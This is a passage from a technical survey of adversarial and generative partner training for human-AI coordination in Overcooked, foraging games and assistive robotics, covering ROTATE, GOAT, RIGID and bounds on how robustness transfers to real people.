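The added terms also push training towards partners with whom high scores are possible. In the joint-or-solo game, which has only one state, the equally weighted objective is 26 − 6*p* for a helper and 8 + 4*p* for a saboteur. The helper's total is higher for every *p*, so the method would generate only helpers and the agent would always play the joint plan, as it does under the self-play benchmark. This fits the aim of Wang and colleagues, who restrict the problem to competent partners acting in good faith, but it also means that ROTATE isn't a defence against attackers.

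They tested it in the five standard kitchens and in Level-Based Foraging, where two players on a small grid have to pick up three apples together. Each task had 9 to 13 partners the agent had not met in training. Some were ordinary trained policies, some came from a form of adversarial diversity called BRDiv, and others followed hand-written rules. Each score was the agent's return as a fraction of the estimated best-response return with that partner. The best-response return varied widely. In *Coordination Ring*, it was 72.5 points with an onion cook and about 250 with the best trained partner.

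ROTATE did significantly better than five other methods in five of the six tasks. The other methods were BRDiv, CoMeDi, versions of PAIRED and worst-case training adapted to partners, and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with many self-play policies saved at different stages of learning. Worst-case training did surprisingly well in *Asymmetric Advantages*, where each cook can make soup alone and a hostile partner can do little harm. It was the weakest of the five methods in *Forced Coordination* and Level-Based Foraging, where the players need each other.

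When Wang and colleagues measured regret over whole episodes instead, ROTATE did worse in every task except *Asymmetric Advantages*. This comparison kept everything else the same, so it is better evidence for the new objective than the comparison with other methods, for which they tuned ROTATE and BRDiv but not the other four. Each result rests on only three training runs.

### Partners that make the outcome uncertain

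Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid the benchmark. Their partners are copies of the agent that act at random with probability ε at each timestep and otherwise follow the agent's current policy. ε is again a takeover probability, but the takeover actions are random instead of chosen by an adversary. Each new partner gets its own ε between 0 and 1, and some partners have a lasting bias in their random actions, such as a tendency to go left.

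The program plays ten games with each candidate and keeps the candidates whose returns vary most. Suppose a game earns either 0 or 200 points. If the agent succeeds half the time, the variance is 10,000. If it succeeds nine times in ten, the variance is 3,600. If it always succeeds or always fails, the variance is zero, so the program also drops partners who reliably ruin the game.

Variance is only a rough substitute for regret, however. In the joint-or-solo game, an agent that follows the joint plan with a partner who sabotages at random half the time earns either 0 or 10, for a variance of 25. But the joint plan is already the best response to this partner, so the agent has nothing to learn. An agent that always works alone earns 4 every time with a helper, so its variance is zero, although its regret is 6.

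The tests used the five standard kitchens and between four and nine unfamiliar partners in each, including some that acted at random or stood still. The table compares the full method with a version that skips the selection step and with E3T, an earlier method that uses a fixed ε and unbiased random actions:

| Kitchen | E3T | Varied partners, no selection | Varied partners, selected by variance |
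| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cramped Room* | 101.3 | 106.9 | 108.1 |
| *Asymmetric Advantages* | 127.9 | 164.0 | 181.4 |
| *Coordination Ring* | 58.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| *Counter Circuit* | 55.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| *Forced Coordination* | 41.3 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Average | 76.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

Two methods that train the agent with a ready-made population of 48 partners averaged 45.2 and 67.8, although both did slightly better than the full method in *Forced Coordination*.

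Most of the improvement over E3T came from varying the partners. Selection added 4.4 points on average, and about four fifths of that came from *Asymmetric Advantages*, the kitchen where the cooks need each other least. These results only weakly support the idea that choosing partners carefully matters more than varying them.

In a small study with 12 people and 144 games, the agent trained by the full method earned higher returns than a self-play agent, one of the population methods, and E3T. The players also found that agent less frustrating. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) later added tests in Level-Based Foraging.

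The 2025 study also chose partners and kitchen layouts together. Since some layouts allow higher scores than others, Ruhdorfer and colleagues divided the variance by the square of the average return. If a game either succeeds or earns nothing, and succeeds with probability *q*, the new score is (1 − *q*)/*q*. It is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 9 when it succeeds one time in ten, so the method now favours pairings that almost always fail. Even so, the resulting agents averaged 58.9 points across three layouts, compared with 49.9 for agents trained on random partners and layouts.

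### Weak benchmarks and unlikely partners

An adversary rewarded for regret can miss an agent's weaknesses if its benchmark is poor. In the joint-or-solo game, suppose the companion that sets the benchmark has not discovered the joint plan and works alone when paired with the helper. An agent that also works alone then appears to have no regret, although its true regret is 6. The adversary earns no reward for presenting the helper, so the agent's weakness goes uncorrected.

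The estimate can also be too high. PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the agent's average. With a partner who sabotages at random half the time, an antagonist and an agent that both play the joint plan would both average 5. But the antagonist's best of ten attempts would almost certainly earn 10, so the estimated regret would be about 5 when the true regret is zero. ROTATE predicts the companion's future return with a neural network, which reduces the effect of luck but adds prediction errors. Wang and colleagues tried another way of estimating regret, which did better in some tasks and worse in others.

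Choosing partners by regret can misdirect training even when the benchmark is exact. In the single-round game, the agent can't tell a helper from a saboteur before it chooses, so its largest regret can't fall below 2.4. Against an unrelated partner, the agent might have a regret of 2 that it could remove entirely by practising. The adversary would never present this partner, because the helper or the saboteur always gives a higher regret.

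Regret also doesn't account for how common each type of partner is. If one partner in ten is a saboteur, the joint plan earns 9 on average, the solo plan 4 and the minimax-regret mix 7. Whatever the proportion of saboteurs, the mix never earns more on average than the better of the two plans, so it makes sense only for a designer who doesn't know that proportion or doesn't want to rely on it.

In a kitchen, the partner who causes the most regret may be one the agent will never meet. A cook who works well alone but stops whenever anyone else moves can cause a busy agent high regret, because the agent would have scored more by standing still. An adversary rewarded only for regret could spend much of the training on this cook, leaving the agent little practice with people who sometimes fetch a plate too early.

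## Keeping the adversary close to plausible human behaviour

A designer can keep implausible partners out of training by requiring the adversary to behave roughly as people do. One method sets a hard limit by training a model on examples of ordinary play and letting the adversary choose only among partners the model can generate. The other lets the adversary behave as it likes but reduces its reward the further its behaviour departs from the examples. Both methods depend heavily on who provides the examples.

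### A model that generates cooks

Chaudhary and colleagues use a hard limit in Generative Online Adversarial Training (GOAT), a method they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. GOAT relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct examples, in this case recorded games. The encoder turns a player's behaviour in a game into a code of 16 numbers, which should capture the player's style. The decoder takes this code and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action.

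The two networks learn together by maximizing

log-probability of the recorded actions − β × (divergence of the codes from a standard normal distribution).

The first term rewards codes that carry enough information to reproduce the player's actions. The second keeps the codes clustered around zero without large gaps, so a code drawn at random from the normal distribution will probably produce a sensible player. During training, Chaudhary and colleagues raised β from 0 to 1 and saved several versions of the model.

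The examples came from 100,000 games between simulated agents. These agents came from Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), an existing method for producing a varied population of partners. Once the model has learned from the games, the designer freezes the decoder, so that nothing in the later training can change it. The adversary is a separate, much smaller network that searches for troublesome codes:

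1. The program draws a random code from the normal distribution.
2. The adversary converts it into a new code.
3. The frozen decoder uses the new code to play as a partner.
4. This partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the agent.
5. The adversary learns to increase the regret, here the first score minus the second, and the agent learns to reduce it.

In symbols, training looks for

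min over agents, max over adversaries, of the regret averaged over random codes.

The adversary makes one decision per game, before the game begins, and can't react to what the agent does. If the model has learned to imitate a cook who walks anticlockwise, the adversary can select that cook, but it can't send the cook to the plate dispenser at the worst moment unless the cook would have gone there anyway.

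Chaudhary and colleagues plotted the codes that the adversary chose during training. The codes were spread over the whole range at first, then gathered in one region. After a few rounds they moved to another, presumably because the agent had learned to cope with the partners in the first region.

This limit is loose because the decoder accepts any 16 numbers, including combinations far from any it encountered in training, which could produce unpredictable cooks. The adversary could look for such codes because the agent has trouble with the cooks they produce. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore penalize the adversary for moving away from the normal distribution and put bounds on the average and spread of its codes.

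They also checked what this kind of model can generate in a one-move game, where two players earn a reward only if their choices are compatible. They trained the model on four cooperative policies, using two-number codes. When they varied the numbers, the model produced only choices from those four policies. This is encouraging, but a one-move game has no history. In a kitchen game, the decoder's predictions depend on the game so far, and playing with an unfamiliar agent can lead to situations absent from the training examples.

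### The cook in the corner

Chaudhary and colleagues say the model "is not capable of simulating self-sabotage or handshaking behaviors" because it learned only from cooperative play and the adversary can't retrain it. But one of their experiments shows that freezing the model doesn't guarantee a cooperative partner.

This experiment replaced regret with the worst-case objective and used *Multi-Strategy Counter*, a larger kitchen where the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes. The adversary mostly stayed in one small region of codes, where the partners earned very little. One of those partners stood still in a corner. The agent trained this way scored lower with a human proxy than the agent trained with regret.

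Chaudhary and colleagues accept that some of the model's partners are unproductive, but they don't count this as sabotage. A cook who stands in a corner may just be incompetent. The distinction matters little for training, because an agent in *Forced Coordination* can't get anything done with an idle partner, whatever the reason.

It isn't clear how a model trained on cooperative play learned to stand in a corner. The recorded games may have included some bad ones, since the researchers drew games evenly from all the pairs in the population, and two simulated cooks with incompatible habits might have spent much of a game stuck. Another possibility is that a code halfway between two sensible styles produces a cook who follows neither.

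Regret removes the incentive to use this partner, because its copies score nothing together, but it still rewards a partner that sabotages anyone who fails a handshake. A cook might, for example, misplace a plate to test whether it is playing with a stranger. Only the frozen model rules out such a cook, and only if the example games contain nothing like that test. That seems a fair assumption for MEP, which doesn't reward policies for scoring low with each other. But a model trained on the plate-blocking cooks that Lauffer and colleagues found could well learn to block plates.

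### Forty people and two kitchens

Chaudhary and colleagues first compared GOAT with four other methods that train with simulated populations, pairing each method's agent with a human proxy. The main comparison was with GAMMA, which draws random codes from the same kind of model and has no adversary. The others were CoMeDi, fictitious co-play, and training directly with the MEP population. GOAT scored highest in both kitchens tested, *Counter Circuit* and *Multi-Strategy Counter*, and improved faster during training.

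The researchers then recruited 40 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played six rounds of Overcooked with a different agent each time, in random order. One of the six agents had trained with a partner that imitated recorded human play. For each round, the program picked one of five runs of that agent's training method, so the results don't depend on a single lucky run.

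In *Multi-Strategy Counter*, people scored 38% more with GOAT than with the previous best method, GAMMA. In *Counter Circuit*, there was no significant difference between GOAT and either GAMMA or MEP. The appendix gives these p-values for the comparisons between GOAT and each of the other methods:

| Compared with GOAT | *Counter Circuit* | *Multi-Strategy Counter* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAMMA | 0.349 | 1.31 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
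| MEP | 1.0 | 3.48 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Trained with imitated people | 5.19 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.20 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| CoMeDi | 1.93 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.50 × 10⁻¹⁸¹ |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.71 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2.24 × 10⁻⁵³ |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. With ten comparisons, some small p-values are likely to occur by chance, so Chaudhary and colleagues required p to be below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. By this standard, GOAT beat all five methods in *Multi-Strategy Counter* and three of the five in *Counter Circuit*.

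These p-values are far too small for a study of this size. If each method had 40 separate scores, the averages would have to be nearly 400 standard deviations apart for a t-test to give the smallest p-value in the table, which can't happen in a game where people's scores vary. The calculation may have treated many measurements from the same game as if they were independent. The 38% difference could still be real, and it is large enough to matter, but the p-values don't show how certain it is.

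Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the best methods did equally well in *Counter Circuit* because they were all close to the highest possible score. That may be right, but a non-significant difference in a small study doesn't show that two methods are equal. GOAT's lead over GAMMA and MEP in this kitchen appeared with the proxy but not with people.

The players also rated each agent on five-point scales for how well it adapted to them and how human-like and frustrating it was. They found GOAT more adaptable in the harder kitchen. Its frustration ratings were comparable to those of the other methods, so its higher scores did not clearly make it less frustrating to play with.

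There is also an independent comparison of GOAT and GAMMA, with simulated partners. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, tested both methods in games where each player sees only the surrounding area. They used 12 partners that none of the agents had met in training:

| Layout | GAMMA | GOAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 163.3 | 165.5 |
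| Hallway | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| FC | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Ring | 48.5 | 77.3 |

The standard errors range from about 3 to 11 points, so GOAT was clearly ahead only in Ring. Searching for difficult codes therefore helped a lot in that layout and made little difference in the other three. Neither method was designed for games with a limited view, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

Yang and colleagues also identify a problem with using a generative model as a constraint set. If the encoder receives only part of each game, it can give overlapping codes to players who behave differently out of sight. The decoder then blurs their styles together, leaving the adversary fewer distinct partners to choose from. To reduce this, they first train an encoder on everything visible to either player, then train a second encoder, which receives only one player's view, to produce similar codes. Their full method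 scored higher than GOAT in all four layouts, including 249.0 in Open and 125.8 in Ring. But it also gives the agent a way to estimate where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next, so the improvement may not come entirely from the better generative model.

### A penalty for unnatural movement

With a hard limit, the designer must decide in advance what counts as plausible. RIGID, a method for testing robots that assist people, avoids that decision by trying many levels of plausibility. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) start with a trained robot (the agent) and a reference set of human movements. They keep the robot's policy fixed and train simulated people (the adversaries) to make the robot fail while still moving like the people in the reference set.

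Each adversary maximizes

−(robot's return) − λ × (divergence from the reference behaviour),

where λ sets the penalty for moving unnaturally. With λ = 0, the adversary only tries to make the robot fail. With a very large λ, it copies the reference behaviour. Nakanishi and colleagues' soft limit on false observations has the same structure, with β in place of λ.

The joint-or-solo game shows how the penalty works. Suppose the reference partner ruins the joint plan by mistake 10% of the time, the agent always plays the joint plan, and the divergence is χ², a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the adversary sabotages with probability *q*, the penalty is λ(*q* − 0.1)²/0.09, and the best choice for the adversary is *q* = 0.1 + 0.45/λ, up to a maximum of 1:

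| λ | How often the adversary sabotages | Agent's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very large | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 or less | 100% | 0 |

An agent that always works alone earns 4 at every value of λ. The joint player therefore earns more than the solo agent when λ is above 0.9 and less when it is below. Testing both agents at a single value of λ would not show that their ranking changes.

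Calculating the divergence exactly is impractical for a simulated human body, so RIGID estimates it with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the adversary's behaviour from the reference behaviour. Its training target is −1 for reference examples and +1 for the adversary's. The adversary and the discriminator are trained alternately, so the adversary has to keep finding ways to harm the robot that the discriminator can't easily recognize. With a perfectly trained discriminator, the penalty corresponds to a form of χ² divergence.

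Each finished adversary gets two scores. Naturalness is how often the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the reference behaviour. Adversarialness is the harm it does to the robot's return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. He and colleagues plot every adversary on these two axes and connect the outermost points to form the natural-adversarial frontier, which shows the most harm RIGID found at each level of naturalness. A good robot has a low frontier, or at least one that drops steeply as naturalness rises, because only very strange movements make it fail.

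The area under the frontier summarizes the curve in one number, and a smaller area means a more robust robot. But the area doesn't show how natural the harmful movements are, which is what a designer most needs to know. Suppose one robot suffers harm of 0.9 from movements with naturalness below 0.5 and 0.1 from all others, while a second suffers 0.5 at every level of naturalness. Both areas are 0.5, but only the first robot works well with people who move normally. He and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole curve.

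Small changes in λ can cause sudden jumps in naturalness, so evenly spaced values may miss part of the frontier. RIGID first tries a wide range of values, then adds more where the largest jump occurred. One frontier required 54 separately trained adversaries and 648 hours of processor-core time.

### A robot that scratches an itch

He and colleagues tested RIGID in a simulation where a robot arm, mounted on a chair, scratches an itch for the person sitting there. The itch is in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows which. The robot and the person both earn reward when the robot scratches the right place and lose reward when it touches the body elsewhere. The robot succeeds if it keeps useful contact for 25 of the 100 timesteps in an episode.

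The researchers first trained a simulated person and a robot together. They then froze the simulated person and trained a new robot to help it, and the new robot succeeded almost every time. They used forty episodes with this pair, about ten minutes of simulated interaction, as the reference set.

The robot had a near-perfect record, but RIGID found many adversaries with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8 that made it fail. In some of the failures RIGID found, the robot arm hit the person's head.

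He and colleagues then checked the frontier with people in virtual reality, using two robots trained the same way from different random starting points. Eight newcomers played the seated person and cooperated normally. One expert, a member of the research team, tried to make the robots collide with the body. All of their movements fell below RIGID's frontier, so RIGID had found movements at least as natural and more harmful.

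He and colleagues take this as evidence that the frontier covers the failures people can cause. This evidence is rather weak, because eight newcomers and one attacker can try only a small range of movements. Using a second measure of naturalness also uncovered failures that the discriminator-based search had missed, so the original frontier was incomplete even in simulation.

The expert's experience agreed with the areas. The robot with the larger area was easier to defeat, and it began to rotate out of control when the expert simply held out an arm. This is one person's report on two robots, but it suggests that the measure can detect real differences.

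Another 15 newcomers judged whether the naturalness scores made sense. They saw reference behaviour beside two movements with similar scores, one from RIGID and one from a virtual-reality player, and chose the closer match. They found no large difference between the two. However, they compared still images from single timesteps, so they couldn't judge whether a whole sequence of movements looked natural.

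The discriminator has the same limitation, because it has no memory. A person could hold out an arm, pull it back just before the robot arrives, and repeat this for the whole episode. Each position would be ordinary, so the discriminator could score the behaviour as natural. He and colleagues acknowledge that a discriminator without memory can miss unusual timing.

The score can also rate normal human movement as unnatural. In this task, He and colleagues base naturalness partly on the robot's position, its speed and the contact forces. A collision changes all of these, so an episode may look unnatural because the robot failed.

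Researchers can also use RIGID to compare training methods. In the table, population training means training one robot to help three different simulated people. PALM is an existing method in which the robot learns to recognize different patterns of human behaviour. The last method trained the standard robot further with some of the adversaries that RIGID found.

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
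| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 0.630 | 1.00 |
| Population training | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues write that the existing methods for improving robustness reduced the area. The table supports this for population training but not for PALM, which had a larger area than standard training and succeeded less often. The differences between the first three methods may not be meaningful, because each frontier depends on an imperfect search and the table gives no estimate of how much the area would vary across repeated searches.

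Population training clearly reduced nominal performance. The area fell by 7%, but the robot now failed in about one episode in six.

For fine-tuning, He and colleagues hand-picked the adversaries that did the most harm at naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8, and used them in 15% of the training. This reduced the area by 25% without lowering the success rate. The robot still trained mostly with the original simulated person, which may be why it didn't become worse at ordinary help.

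But RIGID supplied both the extra training partners and the final measure of robustness, so the robot may have improved more on the kinds of failure that RIGID tends to find than on others. The virtual-reality players met only robots with standard training, so it isn't known whether the fine-tuned robot would be safer with people.

### Whose behaviour counts as natural?

Neither GOAT nor RIGID compares its adversary with real people. GOAT's model learned from simulated cooks, although Chaudhary and colleagues describe its partners as "human-like" in their conference slides. RIGID's reference set comes from a single simulated person that had learned alongside a robot, and He and colleagues warn that the quality of this simulated person limits their naturalness score.

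This can lead to errors in both directions. For example, someone who needs a robot's help might have a tremor. If a simulated person is trained only to get an itch scratched, nothing in its training would produce a tremor, so the discriminator would probably treat one as unnatural. A designer reading the frontier might then dismiss failures caused by tremors as unlikely. Conversely, if the simulated person has an odd habit that no human shares, an adversary can imitate it without being penalized, and the robot may spend its training adapting to it.

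The virtual-reality study's results with newcomers leave this question open, because the newcomers may have moved more like the reference set than other people would. Before they began, they watched three episodes with the simulated person, and the researchers asked them to make similar movements in their own way.

GOAT's result in *Multi-Strategy Counter* shows that an agent can work well with people without training on examples of human play. This may be because simulated cooks are similar enough to people, or because the agent benefited mainly from practising with many competent and difficult partners, whether or not they resembled people. A direct test would train two GOAT agents, one with a model of simulated cooks and one with a model of recorded human play, and compare them in the same human trial.

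This is difficult in Overcooked because there is too little human data. Carroll and colleagues recorded only a tiny fraction of the number of games that GOAT's model learned from. It would be easier in Hanabi, where Dizdarević and colleagues already have human games on that scale. RIGID needed only ten minutes of examples, so recording real people for the itch task should be feasible, although ten minutes from a few healthy volunteers would hardly represent everyone the robot might help.

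Some recent studies try to make simulated partners more like people instead. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) cites evidence that "behaviour preference" agents vary more like human teams than other simulated populations do. Each of these agents gains or loses reward for particular events in the game, so it develops its own preferences. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trained 24 of them to cover a wide range of styles. A population like this could replace the MEP agents in GOAT's model, although the designer would still have to decide which preferences people are likely to have.

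*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) instead gives partners some of the limits of human cognition, in a real-time task where teammates control different parts of the same system. These partners behaved broadly like the real players they were compared with. GOAT's cooks and RIGID's simulated person were not compared with real people in this way before training began.

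Keeping the adversary closer to human behaviour hasn't yet produced a measurably better agent. When every agent played with the same set of simulated partners, the one trained with the constrained partners did about as well as agents from two standard population methods. The constrained partners were the hardest for every agent to work with. A trial with human teammates was still unfinished when the paper appeared. Its results could differ, because working well with simulated partners may not take the same skills as working well with people.

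Making partners more realistic can also make them less varied. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) trained simulated people for a robot that physically helps people with movements such as standing up. It used an adversarial motion prior, which, like RIGID's discriminator, rewards movements that resemble a reference set. "Adversarial" refers to the contest with the discriminator; the simulated people were not trying to make the robot fail. Without the prior, the simulated people learned unnatural postures that earned reward but made realistic cooperation impossible. With only the prior, they moved realistically but with the least variety of any version tested. The full method added other training objectives to recover some of the variety.

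A strong penalty may leave the adversary with too few behaviours to expose the agent's weaknesses. The size of the penalty should depend on how much real people differ from the reference set, which a designer can find out only by observing people.

What counts as plausible also depends on which people the designer has in mind. He et al. give purely hostile behaviour little weight because they consider it unlikely when a robot is helping someone, and GOAT's adversary gains nothing from a partner that can't cooperate even with a copy of itself. Those are reasonable choices if everyone wants the task to succeed. But an attacker at the plate dispenser is a real person too, and that person's behaviour would look implausible compared with a reference set containing only cooperative play. To prepare for attackers, a designer would need examples of how people attack.

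## Why robustness to an adversary need not carry over to people

Training against a constrained adversary prepares an agent for simulated partners. The argument that this preparation carries over to people has five premises:

1. Training finds a policy that does well with every partner in the constraint set.
2. Real people behave like some partner in the set, or nearly so.
3. Small differences in a partner's behaviour cause only small losses.
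4. People don't change their behaviour in response to the agent.
5. The training reward measures what people want from a partner.

If all five are true, the agent should do nearly as well with a person as with its worst allowed partner, or better. If any is false, the agent may still do well, as GOAT's agent did in *Multi-Strategy Counter*, but the argument is no longer a reason to expect it.

### Finding a policy that handles every allowed partner

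As Li and colleagues pointed out, training can stop at a policy that no small step improves. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) analysed this in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* for MEP, the population method that supplied GOAT's example games. MEP trains the agent mostly with the partners it does worst with. If MEP always picks the worst of these partners and returns change smoothly with the policy, training reaches a local maximum of the agent's lowest return across the population. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that this agent's lowest return is at least as high as that of an agent trained for the best average. Their proof doesn't establish this, because a local maximum only has to be at least as good as nearby policies.

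The result also covers only a finite population of partners. The experiments used five policies, each saved at three stages of training, whereas a budget or a generative model allows far more partners than anyone could list.

The best reply is that designers can check the finished agent by freezing its policy, training new adversaries within the constraint set and measuring the damage they do. But these adversaries can miss weaknesses. In the coin game of Lauffer and colleagues, for example, the regret attack found a weakness that the score attack missed, so a designer needs several kinds of search. Even a perfect search may only confirm that the guarantee is worthless, as it is in *Forced Coordination* if the constraint set includes a cook who stands still.

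### Mistakes that repeat

Simulated partners often make mistakes at random, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose a situation comes up 20 times in a game, and players respond badly 10% of the time on average. If the mistakes are independent, each player makes about two per game. If they come from a habit that one player in ten has, that player makes 20 and the others make none. An agent trained only with random mistakes has no reason to treat one mistake as a sign that the partner will repeat it.

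The standard model of imperfect people, Boltzmann rationality, has this limitation. It assigns each possible course of a game, or trajectory, a probability proportional to

exp(β × return of the trajectory),

where a higher β means a more rational person. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same confidence as before, because past choices don't affect its predictions.

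Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same formula to whole policies:

probability of a policy ∝ exp(β × expected return of the policy).

In the model, a person draws one policy and keeps it, so each action is evidence about later ones. If someone takes route A four days in a row, the model predicts route A on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan also gave more initial weight to policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same state.

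There are far too many policies to list, so they train a neural network that turns a random code into a policy, much as GOAT's decoder does. Unlike the decoder, this network is trained without example games. It learns to produce policies that earn high returns and differ from one another. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from all the player's earlier actions.

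They tested the predictions on recorded games between people in *Cramped Room*, *Coordination Ring* and *Forced Coordination*. Neither Boltzmann rationality nor a self-play agent did better than random guessing in any of the three. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human games, although it used only the earlier part of the game it was predicting. People's departures from good play therefore contain patterns that a model of independent errors does not capture.

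It is less clear how much an agent gains from training with such partners. Agents trained with them scored higher with a human proxy than agents trained with Boltzmann-rational partners. But agents that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that couldn't, even though an agent would need memory to notice a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. Their model also assumes that people are close to optimal, which a confused beginner may not be.

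Errors can be systematic in other ways. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the state, so that a cook can make fewer errors at the pot than in the corridor. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) argues that people's actions depend on their recent history and intentions as well as the current state. Adding a summary of recent behaviour to an imitation model raised its score with a human proxy in *Cramped Room* from 115.8 to 151.8.

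A person may also be pursuing a different goal competently. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues represent such a person as a partner with a hidden reward function. The training has these steps:

1. The program picks random rewards and penalties for events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.
2. A partner learns to maximize this hidden reward, while a companion learns to maximize the ordinary game score alongside it.
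3. The program repeats this many times and keeps partners whose games differ in how often each event occurs.
4. The agent trains with these partners and with an equal number of MEP partners, for a pool of 36.

Yu and colleagues prove that some hidden reward can account for any fixed policy that depends only on the current state. The proof is little help in predicting behaviour, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes every policy a best response and so accounts for all of them. It also doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent. The more useful part is the guess that people's preferences concern a small number of events.

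### Building the set from recorded play

A designer who doesn't trust any theory of human error can define the constraint set from recordings. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, do this for a single partner or opponent whose policy is unknown but fixed. A model of this player is consistent with the data if it matches the player's behaviour in every recorded situation. Elsewhere, it may do anything. The agent's policy solves

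max over agents, min over consistent models, of V(agent, model).

As long as a game stays within recorded situations, all models consistent with the recordings behave alike, so the agent can fully exploit what the recordings show. Beyond those situations, the agent has to assume the worst, so it leaves them only if the worst outcome outside is better than what it could get by staying.

The agent is guaranteed to do at least as well with the real player as with the most damaging model, because the real player is one of the consistent models.

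One of their tests is a race in which the first player to reach an exit wins its points and the other loses the same number. The agent can head for exits worth 1, 16 or 256 points, and the more valuable ones are farther away. In the recorded games, the player in the agent's position always heads for the 256-point exit, and the opponent heads for one worth 64. A model that imitates the opponent predicts this same move whatever the agent does. An agent trained against that model heads for the 16-point exit and wins in training. But the real opponent responds by taking a nearer exit worth 4, so the agent loses 4 points. The conservative agent takes the 1-point exit and wins. When other recordings show the opponent still heading for 64 after the other player heads for 16, the conservative agent takes the 16 points.

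Exact consistency is impractical, so the training algorithm, Constrained Self-Play, uses a penalty instead. The model learns to minimize

agent's return + C × average of −log(probability of the recorded action),

where C sets the importance of matching the recordings. Wu and colleagues prove that the resulting agent's guarantee falls short of the best possible one by an amount that shrinks to zero as the model's fit to the recorded situations becomes exact. (Their published formula for this amount appears to omit a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it's safer not to calculate with it.)

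The theorem requires both players to see the full state, training to converge, and the model to fit closely in every recorded situation. It also requires the recorded player to follow a single fixed policy based on the current state, which is a demanding condition for a person. The guarantee covers only the person in the recordings, and someone else may behave differently in the same situations.

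Wu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative tasks add a further difficulty. In situations the recordings don't cover, the most damaging teammate consistent with them is one who refuses to cooperate. For example, if no recording shows what a cook does when soup is ready in a second pot, the agent has to allow for the cook blocking the plate dispenser in that situation. The agent may do best by keeping to situations in the recordings, even where a better way of working together exists. The published experiments were all competitive games against trained programs, so they don't show how much this caution would reduce performance with people.

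### How small departures add up

A simulated partner built from recordings or a good theory may behave much like a real person, but the remaining differences can still hurt performance badly over a long game.

Suppose that in every state, the total variation distance between the person's policy and that of an allowed partner is at most ε. To compare their returns, imagine two copies of the game with the same agent and the same chance events, one with the person and one with the partner:

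1. As long as the two games are in the same state, the random draws can be matched so that the person and the partner choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. The games stay identical until the two choose differently. The probability that this has happened by timestep *t* is at most *tε*, and no probability exceeds 1.
3. After that, the games may have nothing in common. If rewards range from 0 to r_max, the difference at each timestep is at most r_max.

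Over T timesteps, the return can therefore change by at most

r_max × the sum of min(1, *tε*) for *t* = 1 to T.

With the kitchen's 400 timesteps, an ε of 0.01 and a reward of at most 1 per timestep, the first 100 terms add up to 50.5 and the other 300 are each 1, so the possible loss is 350.5. An agent that earns the full 400 with the allowed partner is therefore guaranteed only 49.5 with a person who differs from that partner by one percentage point. Using the exact probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t instead of *tε* lowers the possible loss only to about 303.

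The bound is looser in the real kitchen, because a delivery earns 20 points in a single timestep. It allows an agent that scores 240 points to lose 7,010. Even if the 240 points arrived evenly, at 0.6 per timestep, the bound would allow a loss of 210. Reducing that loss to 2% of the maximum would require an ε of about 0.0001, or roughly one different action in 25 games.

Zhao and colleagues give a similar guarantee for MEP. They call two policies ε-close if the ratio of the probabilities they give each action is always within ε of 1. If the agent earns at least C with every partner in the population, it earns more than

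C × (1 − ε)^T

with a person who is ε-close to one of them. They take this to mean that the score "would not deteriorate too much". But with ε = 0.01 and T = 400, the guarantee is 1.8% of C. If C is 240 points, that is about 4 points, or a fifth of a soup.

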